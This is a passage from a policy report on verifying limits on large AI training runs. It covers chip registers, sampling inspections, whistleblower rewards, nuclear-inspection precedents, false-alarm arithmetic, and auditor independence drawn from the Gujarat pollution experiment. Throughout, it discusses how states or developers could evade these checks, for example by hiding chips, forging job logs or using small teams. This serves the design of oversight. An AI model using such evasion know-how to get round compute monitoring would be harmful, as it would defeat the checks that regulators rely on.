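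Even a difference of 100,000 H100s would be enough for three clusters like the one in the example. To notice one missing cluster, a verifier would have to know the size of a stock of 2.7 million to within about 1%. Public estimates are far less accurate than that.

Chip factories could provide better figures. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate the most chips a factory could have made by counting its lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and measuring its floor area. Scarce components set another limit. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects a shortage of it to restrict Huawei's output. But Epoch AI also expects that shortage to ease by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows, which would make this limit less useful.

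Once a register of chips exists, checking a random sample can be very effective. If a state moves 32,500 of 2.7 million registered chips to a secret site, inspectors who ask to see 250 chips at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Baker and colleagues propose tracking samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, using inspections and perhaps cameras.

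The chip register is the weak point, because most of today's chips were made before any agreement existed. The verifier would have to reconstruct their history from manufacturers' and distributors' sales records, and smuggled chips would be missing from the later records. Customs data would help little with chips that a country makes itself.

### People who know about the secret

A large training run involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Contributor lists usually leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres.

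Suppose 300 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 95%. This falls to 26% if only 30 people know, or if 300 know but fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%. AI makes small teams more practical by taking over engineering work, so evidence from insiders may become weaker as models become more powerful.

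Rewards can encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money and three whistleblowers received $83 million. However, the government they reported to protected those whistleblowers. Someone who reports a secret government project might have to leave the country, and relatives who stay behind might suffer for it.

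Interviews can expose people who do not intend to confess. Inspectors can ask several engineers separately about the same machine and compare their answers. A small team can rehearse its story, but it is harder to prepare every electrician and cleaner who might be asked. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what inspectors could ask, so that they did not use the interviews to collect trade secrets.

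Intelligence agencies do not need the other state's consent, but they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing its source. They can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after asserting that it had banned weapons programmes. International inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and searches after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons. An agreement on AI would need a way to test an accusation before anyone acted on it. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for an explanation to a focused investigation, and then to a temporary shutdown of the suspected cluster.

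### What nuclear inspectors have learned

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same problem for decades. The IAEA checks declared sites by counting and measuring nuclear material, sealing containers and installing cameras. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, it created the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. They can usually visit other locations at 24 hours' notice. At a site they are already inspecting, they can ask to see another building at as little as two hours' notice.

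The nearest precedent for counting chips is the IAEA's check of South Africa's uranium. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors went through years of operating records from its enrichment plants and concluded that the uranium it had declared was consistent with what the plants could have produced. But South Africa had decided to give up its weapons, and it cooperated fully.

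The agency did less well where governments resisted. In 1992 its samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused, and the agency could not force it to let them in. North Korea then announced that it would leave the treaty, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

Outsiders revealed Iran's most important undeclared nuclear sites. An exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France exposed a second one, inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

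States can also stop inspections or decline to use them. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, but these stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member has ever done so. A right to inspect therefore gives little assurance if governments find it too provocative to use.

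### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear material gives inspectors physical evidence that chips do not. It emits radiation, and tiny particles can remain in a building after workers remove the equipment. An inspector who wipes a surface may learn that someone enriched uranium there, and to what level. If a state moves its chips out before an inspection, inspectors cannot tell from the empty room what the chips computed.

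Chips are also easy to store. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an NVIDIA rack that holds 72 chips and takes up about half a square metre of floor. The forbidden run in the example would need only about 13,000 of these chips, which would fit in 180 racks. The racks would cover about 90 square metres, although the aisles, power supply and cooling would need far more space.

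Nuclear inspectors deal with a limited number of specialised facilities, while companies around the world use millions of AI chips for ordinary business. A missing chip may have broken, been resold or been recorded wrongly. The data on the chips is also more valuable to a competitor than the weight of a uranium container. If an inspector copied a leading model, its owner could lose much of the value of an investment of billions of dollars.

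Verification also gets harder over time, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a weapon changes slowly. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent a particular capability from spreading. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do.

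A secret training run is in one respect easier to detect than a hidden weapon. A state can keep a finished weapon in a bunker using almost no power, but a training run needs tens of megawatts and constant cooling for weeks or months, which gives intelligence agencies longer to notice it.

### Military and classified computing

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have legitimate reasons to hide what they compute. Harack and colleagues assume that these organisations will use AI for secret work and that a future treaty may have to cover that work. A state can move a forbidden run to a military base if the treaty exempts military sites, but if the treaty includes them, each side has to accept equipment that its rival helped to design in some of its most secret buildings.

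Nuclear and chemical inspectors use managed access, in which the host covers sensitive equipment or restricts inspectors to part of a building. This could work for counting chips, because inspectors don't need to see the screens. It works less well for checking computations, because the records inspectors would need to see are secret. A state might accept a device that reports only whether a job broke the rules, but it would have to be certain that the device could not report anything else.

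An agreement could also exempt classified computing up to a fixed number of chips. To keep an exempt site from reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year, the limit would have to be about 8,000 H100s. Armed forces that expect to depend on AI would probably want many more. A higher limit would be easier to negotiate but would leave enough chips for a forbidden run. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would at least reduce the number of buildings that need special treatment.

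Rules on AI-enabled weapons are even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate their verifiability as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work. A drone can run a small model on its own processor, and its owner can update the software after the inspector leaves. Limits on large training runs would not prevent this, because many military systems need far less compute.

### Whether a few years would be enough

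Harack and colleagues are optimistic because the tools they rely on do not require a scientific breakthrough. Engineers already know how to encrypt records, monitor cables and secure a data centre, and they can start with the large number of chips in known facilities. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they are more cautious about timing. They expect states to be able to get round the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress.

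The main reason to doubt verification is that a plausible design may fail when a capable state attacks it, and engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices a treaty would need. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal too little about the number and type of chips to track the spread of compute. Epoch AI's later estimates partly address this objection for known sites, but do not show that analysts can find a site whose owner is trying to hide it.

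The five-year estimate also depends on governments paying for the work before they have an agreement to verify. They may be reluctant to pay that early, or to sign an agreement that they cannot yet verify. Pilot projects could help, since two countries could test a gateway in one data centre without accepting any limit on their AI programmes.

States that wanted an agreement sooner could choose a higher threshold. At 10^27 FLOP, roughly the compute behind today's leading models, a hidden 90-day run would need about 325,000 H100s and 400 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites, chip counts and informants would be much more likely to expose a project of that size. A state could still spread the run over a year, using about 80,000 H100s and 100 megawatts. The agreement would not cover runs below the threshold, however capable the models they produced.

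## What the cases share, where they differ and what a toolkit would contain

In every setting the verifier starts from what an organisation declares about itself, then looks for evidence that the organisation cannot rewrite.

| Setting | What the operator must show | Who holds the evidence | Strongest available check | Main obstacle | Status of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with its own chips | It declared every large training run and counted the compute correctly | The developer | An outsider on site compares declared runs with job records and total chip-hours | The developer supplies nearly all the inputs | Outside assessors are in place, but none is publicly known to check compute |
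| Cloud provider | It knows its large customers and reports them | The provider, and customers for their ownership | An auditor matches bills and chip-hours with customer files | Front companies, resellers and customers who split their work | Proposed for compute, in use at banks |
| Chip seller | It sold only to permitted buyers | Every company in the supply chain | Investigators trace chips through sales records to a working machine | No single company has the whole trail | Site visits in use, full tracing proposed |
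| Foreign data centre | The chips are still there and serve permitted customers | The data centre and, in part, the host government | Timed replies from chips, followed by surprise visits | Stolen keys and governments that refuse entry | Both in use, but no public test against a skilled cheat |
| University or public centre | No project exceeded the threshold | The centre's job log and project files | The centre adds up chip-hours for each project | Laboratory-owned machines and shared logins | Logs in use for rationing, not for compliance |
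| Rival state | It has no forbidden training run or hidden data centre | The state, its employees and foreign intelligence agencies | Inspectors look for a random sample of registered chips, backed by intelligence | Hidden sites and chips missing from the register | Intelligence in use, the rest proposed |

The table has no separate rows for power readings, traffic records and repeated computation because a verifier could use them in several of these settings. So far, researchers have tested these methods only on small numbers of chips or in simulations.

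Checking is easiest when two organisations with different interests record the same thing. A cloud provider wants to bill for every chip-hour and its customer does not want to pay for extra ones, so a false bill usually requires both to cooperate. At a university, a project that takes more than its share of the machine leaves less for other projects. A developer that owns its chips has no such counterpart inside the data centre, and the closest it has are the companies that sell it chips and electricity.

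The likely opponent matters as much as the evidence. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. A seal that deters a company at risk of losing its licence may only delay a state that can assign a laboratory to opening it.

### Rules, registers and declarations

Every setting needs a measurable rule, meaning that two competent people would reach the same answer from the same evidence. The rule also determines how much there is to verify. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on the chips an organisation may own requires only a search for undeclared clusters, because what the chips compute doesn't matter. If the rule requires a company to run the model it advertises rather than a cheaper one, the verifier only has to check that the declared work is genuine. A ban on large training runs is more demanding, since the verifier also has to account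 for chips that the operator says were doing something else.

A register of chips and clusters gives the verifier a list to compare with what it finds. For each chip it would record the serial number, public key, owner and site. The register is most useful for checking sellers, foreign data centres and states, and a university would need to be covered only for its large clusters. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes that exporters notify the Bureau of Industry and Security when they ship advanced AI chips, and includes draft regulations. These notices would start a register, but someone would still have to update it when a buyer resold or scrapped a chip.

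*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a treaty's register could also reduce the number of facilities that verifiers need to examine closely. Once they had located the chips, they could rule out facilities that could not support a large training run.

The third item is a standard declaration that asks all operators for the same facts in the same units. It would cover the number and type of chips, their sites, the chip-hours used by each large job or customer, the number format, and the ultimate parent company. Cloud regulation depends on this most, because customers can split their work between providers. But a signed form is weak evidence. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), a commentary on export audits, notes that end-use certificates are only the signer's own claims, and that someone who plans to divert goods will not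 admit it on one.

### Records, samples and inspections

Tamper-evident records, such as a job log whose hash the verifier receives every day, stop an operator from changing its records later without being detected. Developers, cloud providers and states all need them. A university only needs a copy of its log on a machine that its administrators do not control.

Storing the data behind the hashes raises a privacy problem because the data include customers' requests. Baker and colleagues suggest, as one option, that the verifier choose hashes at random, without seeing the data, and that the operator keep only the data behind those hashes. However, an operator that learns the choice while work is under way might change what it does next, so it is safer for the verifier to choose after the operator has committed to a whole batch.

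A sampling plan involves checking all the largest cases and a random selection of the rest, an approach suggested for cloud customers and extended here to records and chips. All settings need one, although for a university it may just mean looking for the few biggest projects.

An inspection procedure specifies who visits, what they test, how they record the result and what happens next. The Bureau already has one for its end-use checks. After a visit, an analyst recommends one of three ratings for a supervisor to approve. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check. The third rating is valuable because it keeps an incomplete check from counting as evidence of either compliance or a violation. After an unfavourable or unverified result, the analyst must take further action,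 such as adding the buyer to a watch list or referring the case to investigators.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined how this worked for all kinds of goods sent to China and Hong Kong. In fiscal years 2020 to 2024 the Bureau selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports for a check. The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, although staff were supposed to submit results within 5 or 10 days. In 13 cases analysts had not put buyers with bad results on the watch list, and in 5 they had not opened the preliminary investigation that the rules required.

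The Bureau's software could not alert anyone to an overdue check, and its managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The Bureau accepted the auditors' recommendations, which include regular reports to a senior official on every open check. A compute regulator that copied the Bureau's old procedure without adding such reports would probably have the same problem.

Inspectors also need a way to find omissions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to get a list of every model a developer built or changed during the audit period, then compare it with training job logs and deployment systems. The guidelines concern security, but the same comparison would help a compute auditor find an undeclared training run.

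### Sensors, secrets and informants

When records are incomplete or the verifier does not trust them, sensors supply evidence. Cloud providers can use the telemetry that chips already report, while an agreement between states would need probes that both sides had examined. Universities rarely need telemetry or probes. A regulator should rely on a sensor only after people have tried to fool it and published its error rates.

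Operators have good reason to refuse access unless their information is kept confidential. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest showing the most sensitive information to only a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The full findings could go to the company's board and in some cases to a regulator, while the public would get a summary. For checks between states, Baker and colleagues would go further and have automated tests report only whether the operator complied, releasing more detail if the answer was unclear. Developers and states need the strongest protection. For a cloud provider's customers, limiting the audit to identities and chip-hours avoids much of the confidentiality problem.

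A whistleblower channel is most useful where one organisation has nearly all the evidence, as developers, chip sellers and states often do. An employee can report a falsified log that would pass every comparison with the company's other records. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) covers a call for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to create a whistleblower programme for reporting chip smuggling. A lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance, because employees may not know about a violation or may be afraid to report it.

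### Why most alarms would be false

When violations are rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, measured over half-minute stretches of readings. Suppose a regulator had a test that performed equally well on whole systems, and used it to monitor 100,000 systems, of which 100 were breaking the rule. The test would correctly flag about 99 systems and wrongly flag about 3,057.

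The test flags about 99 of the 100 violators. It also flags 3.06% of the 99,900 honest systems, or 3,057 of them. Only 99 of the 3,156 alarms are real, which is about 3%. In general, if a share b of systems are in violation, the test detects a share d of violators and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then:

share of alarms that are real = d × b / [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

The regulator would be wrong 97% of the time if it punished everyone the test flagged. A second check on the flagged systems changes the result dramatically, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first test's:

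| Checks failed | Violators | Honest systems | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
| Two | 98 | 94 | 51% |
| Three | 97 | 3 | 97% |

A second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as the job record or a conversation with the person who ran the program. If a classifier has misclassified a climate simulation as training, running it again will probably give the same result.

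Better targeting also makes alarms more reliable. If the regulator first excludes systems too small to break the rule, and one in a hundred of the remaining systems is in violation, about 25% of alarms are real. If one in ten is in violation, the figure is 78%. In the original example, the test is far more reliable when it clears a system than when it flags one, since only one of the roughly 97,000 unflagged systems is a violator. That holds only if violators do not disguise their work.

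Every setting therefore needs a graded series of responses to an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest an escalation for states that runs from a request for an explanation to a temporary shutdown, and it would suit domestic regulators too. They cite experience in arms control that favours a permanent commission of experts to deal with misunderstandings before they turn into accusations. A more intensive investigation, such as one that samples many more chips, takes up the operator's time, which gives the operator a reason to keep good records.

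If that doesn't settle the question, the verifier could ask for access that the rules would not normally allow, such as letting more people read the operator's declarations directly. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter an operator from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. Domestic regulators should be careful with partial penalties, because a court may not uphold a fine for something the regulator could not prove.

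### Combining imperfect checks

As in the example of layered checks on states, if three independent checks each catch half of all violations, together they catch 87.5%. The chance that a violation escapes all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

A shared weakness lowers this figure. Imagine that all three checks use the operator's own logs, and that there is a 30% chance the operator can forge the logs well enough to defeat them all. For each check still to catch half of violations overall, it has to catch about 71% of them when the logs are genuine. Together the three catch:

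0.7 × (1 − 0.286³) ≈ 68%

Three checks that each catch 50% of violations will still catch only 50% together if any trick that defeats one also defeats the other two. This is a danger when checking developers, because a developer may control the software behind its job records, telemetry and reported chip-hours. A seller's invoice, an electricity company's meter and an employee's account are much less likely to fail together.

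More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 3.06% of honest systems, about 9% of honest systems will be flagged by at least one. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts this to about 0.3%, but reduces detection from 87.5% to 50%. One alarm is enough reason to ask questions, but agreement between independent checks is a better basis for a penalty.

### Auditors accredited by the government

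Few regulators have the staff to do all this checking themselves. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald sets out a proposal, developed with Onni Aarne, for private firms to inspect exported goods on the Bureau's behalf. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an auditor accredited by the Bureau. The Bureau would approve the auditor's plan, receive its reports of suspected violations and penalise it for not carrying out the plan. It could make an audit a condition of a licence, or exempt audited exports from needing one.

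Accounting firms could apply, and so could companies such as SGS and TÜV, which already test and certify industrial products. The basic method for AI chips would be a surprise visit in which the auditor counts the servers and examines a few at random. Auditors could also develop cheaper methods. Grunewald estimates that the Bureau would need three people for two to five months to start the programme and six to fourteen people to run it.

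Inspections look very cheap. Grunewald estimates that if auditors visited larger sites more often, about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. These inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 an inspection and $2.50 a chip.

These figures depend on chips being concentrated in large data centres. If the million chips were spread evenly over 140 sites, 70 random inspections a month for six months, or 420 in total, would have a 95% chance of reaching any particular site. With 1,400 smaller sites, the chance would fall to 26%. The estimate therefore suits big cloud companies better than a chain of resellers, where much of the smuggling seems to happen.

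A more basic problem is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports a missing chip may lose the client, and one known for leniency may gain others. Approving the audit plan does not remove this incentive, since an auditor can make every planned visit without checking carefully. The same problem arises when banks hire outside firms to test their customer checks.

Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for contracts can reduce auditing to rubber-stamping. They want auditors of AI companies to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises auditors of US listed companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They list insurers, an industry levy and a regulator-run fund as alternative ways to pay auditors, but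 recommend none because there is little evidence on which works best.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to it for two years.

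The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was often less than the cost of taking the readings.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
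- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at a sample of those plants near the end of the experiment. The auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Most of the auditors' readings for that pollutant were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

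Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the new one. Those plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, gives the reduction as 28%. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither plants nor officials can choose the auditor.

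The researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or central payment achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The findings should transfer best to GPU rental firms, foreign data centres and other settings with many similar sites. Chip counts, like pollution readings, are easy to repeat, and a regulator could assign auditors at random. Paying the auditors centrally would also be affordable, since Grunewald estimates that an annual levy of $2.50 per chip would cover the inspections.

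The Gujarat audit reforms transfer less well to the leading AI developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. With so few developers and auditors, assigning auditors by lottery would keep producing the same pairs. Repeating the measurement is also harder. A second auditor can measure a factory's pollution two weeks later, but a training run is no longer on the chips once it finishes, so the auditor can only examine whatever records the developer was required to keep.

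In Gujarat, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, so owners knew that an honest bad report could hurt them. A compute regulator that never acts on reports should not expect the same response. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in each year under the new system, which was not significantly different from the share under the old one. Independent auditors made the reports more truthful without getting more plants to file them, so they would not help with an operator that hides a whole data centre, where no auditor would be present.

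### Checks for a rental firm and for a developer

If a firm rents out 1,000 H100s from a building in Malaysia, a single customer would need all of them for almost ten months at 40% utilisation to reach 10^25 FLOP. The more pressing questions are whether the chips are still in the building and whether companies with parents in China can use more than about 760 of them, the limit in the November 2026 export rule.

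The regulator could ask for a short list of things:

1. The sellers' invoices and the chip register should agree on how many chips the firm has.
2. Every chip should answer timed challenges from a server in the region.
3. Once a year an auditor chosen by lot should arrive unannounced and have 30 random chips sign a challenge on the spot. If 100 chips are missing, this has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them.
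4. The auditor should add up the bills by parent company and check the ownership of every customer with more than 100 chips. There can be at most nine of these at once.

The levy on 1,000 chips would raise $2,500 a year, nearly enough for one inspection at Grunewald's estimated cost, though tracing the owners of large customers would cost extra. The firm does not need power probes, a gateway or a facility for repeating computations. If the firm were in the United States, the customer checks would also prepare it for the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

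A developer with 100,000 H100s in its own data centre calls for more checks. Its chips supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million, or a third, which the developer would struggle to explain as repairs. But a run of 10^25 FLOP would take only 7 million, or 3.3%. If honest gaps in the records come to 5%, adding up chip-hours will not expose the smaller run.

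This developer should send the regulator a hash of its job log every day. An assessor working on site, as METR's staff already do at Anthropic, could compare the log with declared training runs. The regulator should get chip numbers from the sellers and electricity use from the grid company, partly to check whether the developer has a second building. Employees need a way to report a false log. With so few developers, the regulator would do better to appoint and pay the assessors itself, rotate them, and have another team repeat part of their work from the preserved records.

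Sensors could help with the remaining gap. If the hidden run lasted the full 90 days, power probes on 91 random chips would probably be enough, the same number as in the example of Shavit's snapshots. The regulator should begin with a pilot, because nobody has yet tested the probes in a working data centre. If a probe raised an alarm, the assessor would ask for that chip's job record, and the regulator would consider a penalty only if the record was missing or false.
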